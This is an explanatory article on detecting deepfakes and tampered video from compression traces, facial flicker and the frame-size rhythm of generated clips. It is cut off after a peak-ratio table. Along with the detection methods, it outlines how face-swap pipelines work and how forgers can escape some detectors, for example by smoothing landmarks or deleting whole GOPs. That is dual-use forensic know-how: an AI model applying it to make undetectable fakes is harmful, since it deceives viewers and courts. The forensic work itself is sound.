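# Detecting fake and tampered video from compression traces and facial motion

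## How fake videos are made, compressed and tested

Fake-video detection is the branch of digital forensics that tries to determine, from a video file alone, whether the scene took place in front of a camera as shown. Researchers look for evidence mainly in compression traces and facial motion. Nearly every video online has been compressed by a program that discards detail to save space, which leaves regular marks in the file. These marks change when someone edits the video and saves it again. Software that alters a face often works on one frame at a time, so the face can move wrongly over a second or two even when each frame looks fine on its own. Most recent detectors use a neural network, trained on examples that people have labelled real or fake, to analyse one of these kinds of evidence.

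A file's metadata offers simpler evidence, since it can record the camera, the date and the editing software. However, Verdoliva (2020) points out in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* that social networks routinely delete metadata on upload, and a skilled forger can rewrite it. The remaining evidence is in the picture itself and the way the file stores it.

### Four kinds of fake

A face swap puts the face of one person, the donor, onto another person, the target, in existing footage. The result shows the donor's identity but keeps the target's pose, expression, lighting and background.

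Reenactment changes how a person's face moves without changing their identity. The software takes expressions from a second actor, or mouth shapes from a new soundtrack, and transfers them to the target's face, so that a politician, for example, appears to speak somebody else's words. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists swapping and reenactment as separate types of manipulation. Either can produce a Deepfake, which here means a video of a real scene in which a neural network has replaced or altered a person's face, expression or lip movement.

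Conventional edits are much older. An editor can paste in an object from another recording, clone one from elsewhere in the same frame, or hide one by extending the background over it. An editor can also delete, insert or repeat runs of frames without altering any individual frame, and this alone may completely change the meaning of a scene. In a 2019 clip that Verdoliva mentions, the makers only slowed down footage of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed drunk or confused.

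Generated video has no camera footage behind it at all. An AI model produces every pixel, often from a written prompt.

Each kind of fake leaves evidence in a different place. In a face swap, most of each frame is still genuine footage, so a detector can compare the face with its surroundings. When frames are deleted, every remaining pixel is genuine and only the sequence is wrong. Generated video has no genuine region for comparison, but the file may contain signs, unrelated to faces, that it didn't come from a camera.

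### The classic face swap

The best-known swapping method came from a Reddit user who posted as "Deepfakes", according to *DFGC 2022* (2022), the report of a competition in making and detecting face swaps. It relies on an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder network squeezes a picture into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder network rebuilds the picture from that code. (The encoder network is unrelated to a video encoder, the program that compresses a file.)

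The method trains one encoder together with two decoders, one for the donor and one for the target. The encoder turns each picture of either person into a code, and that person's decoder rebuilds the face from the code. Training adjusts all three networks to make the rebuilt faces as close as possible to the originals. The pictures of the donor do not have to match those of the target. The code must contain what varies from picture to picture, such as expression and head angle, but little about identity, since each decoder rebuilds only one person's face. Because both people share the encoder, the code tends to represent expression and head angle in the same form for both.

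To swap the faces, the forger then encodes a picture of the target and decodes it with the donor's decoder instead of the target's own. If *x* is the picture, E the shared encoder and D the donor's decoder, the fake face is D(E(*x*)), which has the donor's features and the target's expression.

*Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes the rest of the procedure. For each frame of the target's video, the software detects the face and locates its landmarks, numbered points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses the landmarks to rotate and scale the face into a standard position, crops it, and passes the crop through the two networks. It then warps the new face back into the original position, trims it with a mask derived from the landmarks, and smooths the edge.

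The synthetic face is often small. For *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) fed crops of 64 by 64 pixels to an encoder network, which reduced them to a 4 by 4 grid, and ran 200,000 training steps for each pair of people. Their software had to stretch the resulting face to fit the frame, and it blended the edges with Poisson image editing, which matches changes in brightness across a seam instead of the brightness itself. Stretching and blending both leave marks, and Li and colleagues saw blurred faces, mismatched skin colour, visible seams and remnants of the original face in early collections of Deepfakes. For *Celeb-DF* they removed most of those faults by raising the face to 256 by 256 pixels, correcting the colours and enlarging the mask. A detector that depends on such faults may therefore be recognising only the output of older software.

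### Why the face flickers

This procedure treats each frame separately, so the software's estimates of the landmarks vary slightly from frame to frame even when the head is still. A small error shifts the crop, which changes the code and therefore the generated face. The same error also shifts where the software pastes the face back. On a face 200 pixels wide, one pixel of a 64-pixel crop covers about three pixels on the screen. Each frame may look normal on its own, but when the video plays, the face trembles or flickers against a head that moves smoothly.

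Videos made with later image generators also flicker. Many swapping tools use generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025) notes that these tools usually process a video frame by frame and that their output often flickers, especially in long sequences. Diffusion models make a picture by removing random noise in many small steps. In *VFace*, Baliah, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2026) attribute flicker to that randomness, which can produce slightly different faces from two nearly identical frames. They also say that a face's identity drifts over the course of a video because models designed for still images take no account of time.

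Forgers can reduce flicker without fixing its cause. For *Celeb-DF*, Li and colleagues smoothed the landmark positions with a Kalman filter, a standard method for removing noise from tracks. Baliah and colleagues estimate how the pixels move between frames (the optical flow), shift the diffusion model's internal features along with that movement, and mix 20% of the result into the next frame. Other recent tools link the frames inside the generator itself. *GaussianSwap* (2026) lists several video diffusion models whose layers compare frames with one another, and acknowledges that these already give stable results. Flicker is therefore good evidence of one kind of face swap, but its absence is only weak evidence that a video is real.

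### One cycle of compression

A second of uncompressed high-definition video takes up nearly 190 megabytes, but a streaming site typically delivers it in about one. A program called an encoder compresses the video according to a standard, or codec, such as H.264, H.265 or AV1. Most of the reduction is possible because neighbouring frames look alike.

H.264 divides a frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For each block, the encoder searches another, already compressed frame for a similar patch. It stores the offset to that patch, called the motion vector, and the difference between the patch and the block, called the residual. The encoder chooses a match that takes few bits to store, so on a blank wall the motion vector may have little to do with how anything moved.

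The encoder next applies a discrete cosine transform to the residual. This step rewrites a block of pixel differences as a mixture of fixed patterns, with one number for the overall level, others for coarse stripes and gradients, and others for fine detail. Almost all the loss comes in the next step, quantisation, when the encoder divides each number by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. Small numbers, which mostly describe fine detail, become zero and take up almost no space.

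A block of two by two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic, although H.264 transforms blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8. For a residual with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the transform gives four numbers:

- overall level: (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) / 2
- left minus right: (*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*) / 2
- top minus bottom: (*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*) / 2
- diagonal: (*a* − *b* − *c* + *d*) / 2

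Suppose the best match lies three pixels to the left in the previous frame, and the step size is 9.

| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real block (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right) | 112 | 104 | 108 | 101 |
| Matching patch in the previous frame | 100 | 102 | 98 | 101 |
| Residual | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| After the transform (level, left–right, top–bottom, diagonal) | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
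| Divided by 9 and rounded: the numbers in the file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 9 in the decoder | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual after reversing the transform | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Block on the viewer's screen | 109 | 102 | 107 | 101 |

The viewer gets a block that is off by up to three brightness levels out of 255, which nobody will notice. With a step size of 64, all four numbers round to zero. The file then holds only the motion vector, and the viewer sees a copy of the old patch (100, 102, 98, 101). Any faint traces of forgery or of the camera in those differences are lost.

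H.264 uses those two step sizes at quantisation parameters (QP) of 23 and 40, since the step doubles with every six points of QP. Many people instead set a constant rate factor (CRF), which has a similar scale but fixes a target quality. The encoder then varies the QP to meet that target, using fewer bits on simple scenes.

Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) summarise the types of video frame in *Where the Real Clips Came From*. An I-frame is encoded without reference to other frames, so that playback can start there. A P-frame reuses image data from an earlier frame, and a B-frame can also reuse data from a later one. The run from one I-frame to the next is a group of pictures (GOP). With a GOP of 12 frames, a video at 30 frames per second has an I-frame every 0.4 seconds. Each frame's header records its type, so software can list the types without reconstructing any pixels. Unless the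 user specifies a pattern, the common H.264 encoder libx264 assigns frame types according to the content.

The encoder predicts a frame from the decoded version of an earlier frame, rounding errors included, because the viewer's device will have only that version. Errors can therefore carry from frame to frame within a GOP until the next I-frame. Editing software decodes a video to pixels and normally encodes it again after the edit. This is called recompression, and most platforms also do it to uploaded videos. The second encoder usually has only the pixels, not the first encoder's frame types or motion vectors. It divides the video into new GOPs, so a former I-frame can easily become a P-frame.

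### What the networks take in and put out

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, reads a picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid and records where each one responds to a pattern, such as an edge or a patch of noise. Each later layer does the same to the output of the one before it. These layers produce a list of learned features, which has 2,048 numbers in XceptionNet, a CNN that many Deepfake detectors use. A last layer turns this list into one score for "fake". The filters are set during training, so nobody has to specify in advance what a bad seam looks like.

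A plain CNN scores a video's frames one by one, and the detector then averages the scores or combines them in some other way. Passos, Jodas and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* that this usually misses faults that exist only between frames, such as a trembling face. The average does not depend on the order of the frames.

A recurrent network processes a sequence one list of numbers at a time. At each step, it combines the new list with a memory of the earlier ones and passes the updated memory to the next step. After the last step, it outputs a score for the whole clip. The usual types are the LSTM and the GRU, which use different equations to control what the memory keeps. *Recurrent Convolutional Strategies* (2019) describes an arrangement for video in which a CNN turns each frame into a list of features and a recurrent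 network scores the sequence of lists. CNN-LSTM detectors use the same arrangement.

### Accuracy, false positives and AUC

Someone has to choose the threshold score above which a video counts as fake. At that threshold, accuracy is the share of all videos classified correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of real videos classified as fake.

Take three real videos with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and three fakes with 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 gets four of the six right, an accuracy of 67%, and flags one real video in three. Moving the threshold to 0.65 clears that video and raises the accuracy to 83%, though the detector itself has not changed. The AUC avoids the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real video, with ties counting as half. Of the nine possible pairs in the example, the fake scores higher in seven,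 so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being the share of fakes caught plotted against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves.)

A detector can have high accuracy and still mislabel many real videos. On a collection with four fakes for every real video, a program that labels everything "fake" is 80% accurate but has a false-positive rate of 100%. Rössler and colleagues reported a less extreme case when they tested XceptionNet on 1,000 images that they had resized and compressed in unknown ways. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%. It recognised between 81% and 96% of the fakes, depending on the method used to make them, but only 52.4% of the real images, which gives a false-positive rate of 47.6%. This was partly because they labelled an image "fake" by default when the software failed to track a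 face.

A high AUC does not guarantee that a particular threshold will suit another collection of videos, because AUC measures only how well a detector's scores rank fake videos above real ones.

### How Rössler and colleagues built FaceForensics++

Much of the published work on deepfake detection uses one dataset, FaceForensics++, for training or testing. Its forerunner, *FaceForensics* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2018), had 1,004 YouTube videos and a single manipulation method. The 2019 version applies four methods to 1,000 real videos, which produces 4,000 fakes and more than 1.8 million manipulated images.

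The real clips also came from YouTube, through tags such as "newscaster", "interview" and "video blog". The team kept videos of at least 480 lines in which software could follow a face for 280 frames or more, then removed by hand those where something covered the face. The face had to point nearly forwards because the manipulation tools failed on strongly turned heads. For the swaps, they paired people of the same gender whose faces were a similar size on screen, in videos with similar frame rates. The resulting clips show well-lit people talking to a camera, which makes fakes easier both to produce and to detect.

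| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | Identity | The shared encoder network with two decoders |
| FaceSwap | Identity | Fits a 3D face template to the landmarks, renders it with the donor's skin and blends it in; no neural network |
| Face2Face | Expression | Builds a 3D model of each face and transfers 76 expression values per frame; no neural network in the original design |
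| NeuralTextures | Mouth region only | Learns a texture for the target's face and a network that renders it |

FaceSwap and Face2Face use computer graphics, so half the collection consists of face manipulations that are not strictly Deepfakes. Some later papers count five methods because the dataset now also includes the swapping tool FaceShifter. The four original methods differ in how easy they are to spot. When Rössler and colleagues showed single uncompressed frames to 204 people, mostly computer science students, the participants recognised 78% of the DeepFakes images as fake, but about half of the Face2Face images and 32% of the NeuralTextures images.

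Every video comes in three versions. The one the dataset calls raw has had no further compression. The other two, known as c23 and c40, were compressed with H.264 at a setting of 23, which is visually almost lossless, and 40, which is plainly degraded. Detection accuracy falls from each level to the next. YouTube had already compressed the source clips before anyone downloaded them, so even the raw real videos have been compressed before, and the c23 and c40 versions have been compressed at least twice.

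The standard split assigns 720 videos to training, 140 to validation (choosing between versions of a detector) and 140 to the final test. The original evaluation scored single frames, whereas many later papers report one verdict per video, so the two sets of results are not comparable. The split is by video rather than by person. In their 2026 survey of face swapping, Li and colleagues count 885 people in the 1,000 clips. Vladimir Putin, for example, appears in two and Barack Obama in three. Unless researchers check for such repeats, a detector may be tested on a face that was in its training data.

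## Signs that a video has been encoded twice

When someone edits a video and saves it again, the second encoder rounds numbers that the first already rounded, and it usually starts its groups of pictures (GOPs) at different frames. Both leave traces that software can measure, which analysts use to tell whether a file was encoded more than once and sometimes to locate the edited frames or the edited part of the picture.

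### Rounding the same numbers twice

If an encoder uses a step size of 5, the decoder can return only multiples of 5: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on. A second encoder with a step size of 3 divides these by 3 and rounds the results to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. A histogram, which counts how often each stored number occurs, therefore has empty bins at 1, 4, 6 and 9. A single encoding with a step size of 3 would have filled them.

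If the finer step comes first, no bin is empty. A step size of 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and so on, and dividing by 5 and rounding turns these into 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Bins 0, 3 and 6 each receive one of the earlier values and the bins between them each receive two, so the counts rise and fall with a period of three. The table shows how many whole numbers end up in each bin if every original number is equally common.

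| Final bin | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 only | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Step 5, then 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Step 5 only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Step 3, then 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

In a real video most of the numbers are close to zero, so the histogram slopes down on either side of zero, and the gaps or ripples appear on top of that slope. Between the two encodings, the decoder rounds every pixel to a whole brightness level, which can put a few stray values into the empty bins, but the pattern is often still visible. eForensics Magazine's *Passive–Blind Forgery Detection Techniques* reproduces a histogram from one of the earliest studies of the subject, *Exposing digital forgeries in video by detecting double MPEG compression*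 (Wang and Farid, 2006). The histogram is from a twice-compressed MPEG frame and has empty bins at regular intervals.

Some pairs of settings leave no such pattern. If both encoders use a step of 5, the numbers are already multiples of 5, so the second rounding changes nothing. A step of 3 followed by a step of 9 also leaves no pattern, because each final bin receives the same nine original numbers as it would in a single encoding at 9.

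The second encoder must also round the same quantities as the first. This happens most reliably in frames that both encoders store as I-frames, with the blocks in the same positions. In a P-frame, the encoder transforms a residual that depends on the patch it has chosen as a match, so the old multiples are lost. Cropping the picture by a few pixels also disrupts the multiples because it moves the blocks. H.264 predicts blocks from neighbouring pixels even within an I-frame, so the comb is clearest in older MPEG formats.

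### Traces of the old I-frames

Wang and Farid also described a trace that develops over time. Rounding errors carry over within a GOP, so neighbouring frames from the same GOP in the first encoding have similar errors, and one predicts the other well. If the second encoder predicts a frame that was originally an I-frame from the frame before it, the errors do not match and the residual is larger.

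Suppose a video has a GOP of 12 frames, counting from frame 0. If a forger deletes three frames near the start and saves the result with the same GOP length, the old I-frames at 12, 24 and 36 move to 9, 21 and 33. The new encoder places I-frames at 12, 24 and 36, so it stores the old ones as P-frames, and the prediction error jumps at 9, 21, 33 and every twelfth frame after that. Without the deletion, the old and new I-frames would coincide and no jumps would appear. They also coincide if the number of deleted frames is a multiple of 12.

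Fast movement in the scene also raises the prediction error. *Detection of video double encoding with GOP size estimation* (Vázquez-Padín, Fontani and colleagues, 2012) used a more distinctive sign, the way the encoder stores each block. In a P-frame, the encoder has three main options. It can skip the block, which tells the decoder to copy it from an earlier frame and takes almost no space. It can store a motion vector and a residual. Or it can use intra coding, which encodes the block on its own, as in an I-frame.

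When a frame that was first encoded as an I-frame is re-encoded as a P-frame, the number of skipped blocks falls and the number of intra-coded blocks rises. The frame and the one before it carry different rounding errors, so a motionless background no longer matches exactly and the encoder cannot copy it. In smooth areas the mismatch is often a slight change in overall brightness, which takes fewer bits to store as an intra-coded block than as a motion vector with a correction. Both counts return to normal in the next frame.

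Vázquez-Padín and colleagues measure the change in frames where the intra count is higher, and the skipped count lower, than in both neighbouring frames. For each of these frames, they multiply the rise in the intra count by the fall in the skipped count. They then multiply the opposite changes in the following frame and add the two products to get the strength of the trace.

Suppose the intra count goes from 20 to 60 and back to 22 over three frames, while the skipped count goes from 200 to 120 and back to 190. The middle frame scores 40 × 80 + 38 × 70 = 5,860. All other frames score zero. The program then searches for a regular interval between the peaks. Its candidates are the greatest common divisors of pairs of peak positions, and it ranks a candidate higher when there are strong peaks at its multiples and few missing ones.

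With GOPs of 12 frames in the first encoding and 15 in the second, the old I-frames show up as peaks at 12, 24, 36 and 48. There is no peak at 60 because that frame is also an I-frame in the second encoding, and every block in an I-frame is intra-coded anyway. The common divisors are 12 and 24. Only 12 accounts for all four peaks, so the program reports that the video was previously encoded with a GOP of 12 frames.

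Vázquez-Padín and colleagues tested this on 14 standard ten-second test sequences at 352 by 288 pixels, which they encoded once or twice with MPEG-2, MPEG-4 or H.264. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of once-encoded videos, the program detected 80% of the twice-encoded ones, and 94% when the final encoder was H.264. Low bitrates in the final encoding hid the trace, but even at the worst combination of bitrates the program correctly estimated the first encoding's GOP length about half the time. It did best on a sequence with large smooth areas and worst on a heavily textured sequence of a waterfall.

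Amped Software's *Amped Authenticate Update 22874* (2021), which introduced a commercial version of the method for forensic examiners, requires the first encoding to have a fixed GOP length that is neither equal to the new one nor a multiple of it. If the old GOP was 30 frames and the new one is 15, every old I-frame becomes an I-frame again and no trace appears. The original tests also left out B-frames, which later versions of the method can handle. In an analysis of MPEG-2, Vázquez-Padín and Pérez-González (2019) found that performance also depends on how the encoder rounds, specifically on the width of the quantiser's dead zone, the range of small values that it turns into zero.

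### Finding the cut

*A video forensic technique for detecting frame deletion and insertion* (Gironi, Fontani and colleagues, 2014) adapts the block-type method, which detects a second encoding, so that it also locates the edit. The program slides a window of 100 frames along the video and estimates at each position where the I-frames from the first encoding fall. In an uncut video their spacing stays the same throughout, so a break in the spacing marks the cut. If someone has removed 100 frames from a video first encoded with a GOP of 12, all the later I-frames fall four frames off the earlier pattern, because 100 is four more than a multiple of 12.

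Gironi and colleagues tested a program on 10,206 twice-encoded videos and 10,206 that had also lost 100 frames at a random point. They counted a cut as found if the program placed it within 100 frames of its true position, or about four seconds at 25 frames per second. Accuracy, averaged over cut and uncut videos, ranged from 76% for H.264 followed by MPEG-2 to 96% for MPEG-4 followed by H.264. It was 88% when both encodings used H.264.

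The program can also recognise an inserted passage if the passage came from a video with a different GOP length. Telling insertions from deletions was harder. When the first encoding was at 700 kilobits per second and the final one at 100, the accuracy was 56%, close to guessing. As with Wang and Farid's method, a forger who removes a whole number of GOPs restores the original spacing and escapes detection.

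Block edges offer another way to recover the old GOPs. Coarse rounding makes neighbouring blocks differ slightly in brightness, which leaves a faint grid on the picture. *MPEG recompression detection based on block artifacts* (Luo, Wu and Huang, 2008) plots the strength of this grid as a curve and uses it to reveal a video's compression history and detect tampering.

### CNNs that detect a second compression

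The methods above need a person to specify the trace in advance. A CNN can learn it from examples, but only if the scene does not obscure it. A CNN published in 2017 by He and colleagues checks individual frames of H.264 video for "relocated" I-frames, which have become P-frames. In 2019, Nam, Park and colleagues published a two-stream network that classifies I-frames as compressed once or twice. Both networks begin with a high-pass filter, which compares each pixel with a weighted combination of its neighbours. The filter's output is zero on flat areas, so mostly fine texture and compression errors reach the layers that learn.

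*DHNet* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) gives its network histograms instead of pixels. The program applies the discrete cosine transform to the brightness values of a decoded I-frame, in blocks of 4 by 4, 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 pixels. For each block size, it builds one 120-bin histogram per frequency, so the 8 by 8 blocks give 64 histograms. Double quantisation should produce gaps and ripples in these histograms.

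The network has a separate stream for each block size. Each stream consists of three groups of convolutional layers with 3 by 3 or 1 by 1 filters, and each group ends by halving the size of its output. Fully connected layers, in which every input can affect every output, then combine the three streams to produce a label of "single" or "double". A version called DHNet-Q1 also receives the quantiser scale of the latest compression, which the file contains. This helps because normal histograms differ between coarse and fine compression.

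For training and testing, Nam and colleagues cut 988 clips of 256 by 256 pixels from uncompressed videos and compressed them with MPEG-4 at quantiser scales of 3, 5 and 7, where higher is coarser. This produced 2,964 videos compressed once and 5,928 compressed twice, from which they took 120,000 I-frames, half from each group. They left out videos compressed twice at the same scale.

| Network | Accuracy on single I-frames | Once-compressed frames called double |
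|---|---|---|
| He and others, 2017 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Nam, Park and others, 2019 | 69.9% | 48.4% |
| DHNet, histograms only | 88.5% | 12.2% |
| DHNet-Q1, with the quantiser scale | 92.5% | 6.7% |

The two older networks made most of their errors on coarsely compressed video. At scale 7, He's network misclassified 85% of the once-compressed frames as double-compressed, apparently because heavy and repeated compression look alike after a high-pass filter. The comparison puts both networks at a disadvantage, since their designers built them for H.264 and intended He's network for a different task.

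DHNet-Q1 detected 98% to 100% of double compressions when the coarser scale came first, and 80% to 91% when the finer scale came first. This fits the arithmetic of double quantisation, in which coarse followed by fine leaves empty bins and the reverse order leaves only ripples. Taking a majority vote over I-frames from five GOPs, instead of relying on a single frame, raised the accuracy to 95.5%, and using ten GOPs raised it to 97.1%.

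If the two encodings use different GOP lengths, most old I-frames are no longer I-frames, and DHNet performs worse on P-frames. Nam and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the first frame, which is an I-frame in both encodings, and measured an accuracy of 92.45% with GOP lengths of five to seven frames. This solution does not cover trimming the start of the video, one of the most common edits, because the new first frame will usually be a former P-frame.

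### Identical settings and newer codecs

A second encoding with the same quantisation and the same GOPs is the hardest to detect, since it leaves neither gaps in the histograms nor displaced I-frames. *Detecting double compressed MPEG videos with the same quantization matrix* (Aghamaleki and Behrad, 2018) addresses this case for MPEG. For H.265, Nam and colleagues cite a 2019 method that analyses how the quality of I-frames declines under repeated encoding. The idea is that rounding does most of its damage in the first encoding, so an analyst can encode a video again and see how much it changes.

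H.265 divides the picture into blocks of varying size instead of the fixed 16 by 16 pixel macroblocks of H.264, so Amped Software's tool does not support it. Researchers have had to find other measurements. Nam and colleagues list H.265 detectors from 2019 to 2021, including one based on the sizes of the transform blocks and another on the decline in quality of predicted frames. AV1 also varies its block sizes. None of the accuracies given so far comes from H.265 or AV1 video, so they are weak evidence about either format.

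### A region with a different history

A local edit can give one part of a frame a different compression history from the rest. If a video is re-encoded after a face swap and its new blocks line up with the old ones, the background keeps its old rounding pattern and gains a second. The generated face, stretched and blended into place, lacks the old pattern. Verdoliva describes the same effect in JPEG images, where traces of double compression appear everywhere except in the forged region. An object pasted from another compressed image may also bring its own grid of block edges, which seldom lines up with the surrounding grid.

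In *FOCAL*, Verde, Bestagini and colleagues (2020) built a program to find such differences. It cuts each frame into patches of 64 by 64 pixels and passes their brightness values to two CNNs with the same layout. One estimates which of four codecs (MPEG-2, MPEG-4, H.264 or H.265) produced the patch, and the other assigns it one of four quality levels. Block edges are most visible where four blocks meet, and a patch divided into an 8 by 8 grid of blocks contains 49 such corners. Verde and colleagues chose the filter sizes of the five convolutional layers so that they output a 7 by 7 grid with 64 features for each corner. Two fully connected layers then turn these features into four probabilities.

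Each patch therefore has eight numbers, four for the codec and four for the quality. To find a join between two recordings, FOCAL averages the numbers over each frame and measures how much they change from one frame to the next. To find a pasted region, it maps, for each number, how much each patch differs from the frame's average. It then combines the eight maps, giving most weight to those with a strong response in a small area. The codec estimates do not have to be correct, because a consistent difference between two regions is enough.

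In the main test, Verde and colleagues encoded each of five uncompressed videos in 12 ways and combined the versions in pairs. In one set of 330 videos, the encoding changes halfway through, and in another set, it differs inside a central rectangle. Both parts of each video show the same scene, so FOCAL cannot succeed by noticing a change of content. After a final encoding in high-quality H.264, FOCAL achieved an AUC of 0.984 for joins in time and 0.94 for pasted regions. I-frames caused false alarms at regular intervals, and Verde and colleagues discarded these alarms before calculating the score for joins.

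FOCAL's map becomes less reliable when the final encoding is coarse. On a realistic forgery, with one duck removed from a pond and another added, the map stayed satisfactory up to an H.264 setting of 10 and became steadily less reliable at 20 and 30. By Verde and colleagues' formula, those settings correspond to step sizes of about 2, 6 and 20. A setting of 20 does not mean low quality, since even the lightly compressed c23 videos of FaceForensics++ use a coarser one. On this example, ordinary compression would therefore already remove much of the evidence, although Verde and colleagues consider such settings low quality and doubt that a forger would choose them for a convincing fake.

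In *Beyond the pixels*, Johnston (2019) also trained CNNs to estimate compression settings from pixels, using only authentic video. Johnston then used the estimates to detect several kinds of tampering with good accuracy. This approach does not need examples of every new forgery method, but it depends on traces that survive the last encoding.

Error level analysis is a simpler technique from still photography. The analyst resaves a picture as a JPEG at a known quality and subtracts the result from the original picture. Values that an earlier save rounded to multiples of 5 do not change when the new save also uses a step of 5, but a fresh value of 13 becomes 15. A newly inserted face may therefore appear brighter than its surroundings in the difference image. Some researchers feed these difference images to a small CNN, reasoning that they contain little of the scene and much of the compression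 history.

The brightness of a difference image has other causes, however. Saving a picture changes sharp edges and fine texture more than a plain wall, whatever their compression history. Verdoliva notes that practitioners like the technique for its simplicity but that noise intensity alone can easily mislead them. In video, the last encoder may also have rounded some blocks more coarsely than others to save space. A CNN does not remove these ambiguities. If the fakes in its training set were saved once more than the real pictures, it can score well by detecting the extra save, a shortcut that also affects video benchmarks.

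### What double encoding proves

A second encoding shows that the file was processed after the first one, but not that the scene is false. Gironi and colleagues say that detecting multiple compression does little to establish whether the content is reliable, and Johnston observes that online videos are often compressed several times as people move them between platforms. Sending a video through a messaging app, changing its format or trimming its first few seconds can each add another compression.

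Signs of double encoding are nearly useless for judging whether a clip from social media is fake. If a platform encodes every upload again, even a perfect detector will find double encoding in both genuine and falsified clips, as it would in the real and fake c23 videos in FaceForensics++. The platform's encoder may also erase finer traces, including the regional differences that FOCAL depends on.

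Signs of a second encoding carry more weight when someone presents a file as a camera original, for example in court. Suppose an examiner receives 1,000 such files, of which 100 are re-encoded. At the rates that Vázquez-Padín and colleagues measured for a final encoding in H.264, the program would flag 94 of the re-encoded files and 45 of the 900 originals. About two-thirds of the flagged files would be re-encoded, so the claim that those files came straight from a camera would be wrong. Even then, the owner may only have converted the format.

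An examiner can also test whether a file is an original by comparing it with a new recording from the same model of camera. The H.264 standard specifies how to decode a video but not how to encode it, so manufacturers' encoders choose block types and quantisation differently. In *H4VDM*, Xiang, Bestagini and colleagues (2022) used these differences to judge whether two clips came from the same device. Their neural network compares the decoded pictures, frame types, block types and QPs of one GOP from each clip. They trained and tested it on videos from 35 devices. A mismatch would be a reason to doubt that the file is an original, though a match usually identifies only a camera model or firmware version.

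A difference in compression traces between parts of the frame is a more specific sign of tampering than double encoding of the whole file, because every part went through the same final encoder. Explaining the difference still takes information from outside the file, because a broadcaster's logo, a caption or a blur over a bystander's face also gives part of the picture a different compression history.

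A single encoding also doesn't prove that a video is authentic. Some editing programs can cut a recording at its I-frames and copy the remaining GOPs unchanged, which removes part of the scene without re-encoding the video. A person can also film a screen that is showing a fake, and the camera will encode the new file only once. Generated video may also have been encoded only once, when the AI service saved it, so detecting it requires other evidence, such as the sizes of the compressed frames.

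## Frame sizes that give away generated video

Software can list the size in bytes of each compressed frame without reconstructing any pixels. In *The Rhythm of Generated Video*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that these sizes rise and fall at a fixed interval of four or eight frames in clips from several AI models. The pattern comes from the way the models turn their internal data into frames, so it can appear in scenes without faces and in files that an encoder has compressed only once.

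### Several frames from one latent frame

Most current generators work on a small numerical summary of a video, called the latent, instead of on pixels. The decoder of an autoencoder trained on whole videos instead of faces then expands the latent into frames.

The latent has fewer frames than the video. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, describes an autoencoder that compresses the first frame on its own and each later group of four into one latent frame. An 81-frame clip therefore becomes 1 + 80/4 = 21 latent frames. Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) use the same ratio in *CogVideoX*, while HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025) compress eight frames into one in *LTX-Video*. Counting from frame 0, new groups start at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on in the first two models, and at frames 1, 9, 17 and so on in LTX-Video.

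All the frames in a group come from the same latent frame, so they are similar. The first frame of the next group comes from a new latent frame and contains details that an encoder can't predict well from earlier frames. Its residual is therefore larger, and the encoder uses more bits for it. A camera records every frame separately, so its footage has no such groups.

In *Improved Video VAE for Latent Video Diffusion Model*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already described a related fault. Most of these autoencoders are causal, meaning they process each frame using only that frame and earlier ones. The first frame of a group therefore gets less information than the last, and the researchers found that it usually came out worse, making the video flicker. A jump in quality at the start of each group would also enlarge the residual. Wu and colleagues designed an autoencoder that shares information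 equally within a group, so the pulse may be weaker in generators that adopt such a design.

### The peak ratio

Gan and colleagues measure the pulse with the peak ratio, which compares its strength with that of the other fluctuations in frame size. For frame sizes *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the power at frequency *f* is

P(*f*) = (Σ *x*ₜ cos 2π*ft*)² + (Σ *x*ₜ sin 2π*ft*)²

This number is large if the sizes rise and fall *f* times per frame. For a generator with groups of *s* frames, the peak ratio is

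PRₛ = P(1/*s*) / (typical power at other frequencies)

A value near 1 means that nothing stands out at that period.

Suppose eight P-frames take up 20, 12, 11, 13, 22, 11, 10 and 13 kilobytes. For a period of four frames, the cosine takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and the sine takes the values 0, 1, 0, −1, so the power is (20 − 11 + 22 − 10)² + (12 − 13 + 11 − 13)² = 21² + (−3)² = 450. The table also shows the result of swapping the third and fifth sizes.

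| Period in frames | 8 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, original order | 4.6 | 450 | 7.4 | 196 |
| Power, third and fifth sizes swapped | 256 | 10 | 196 | 196 |

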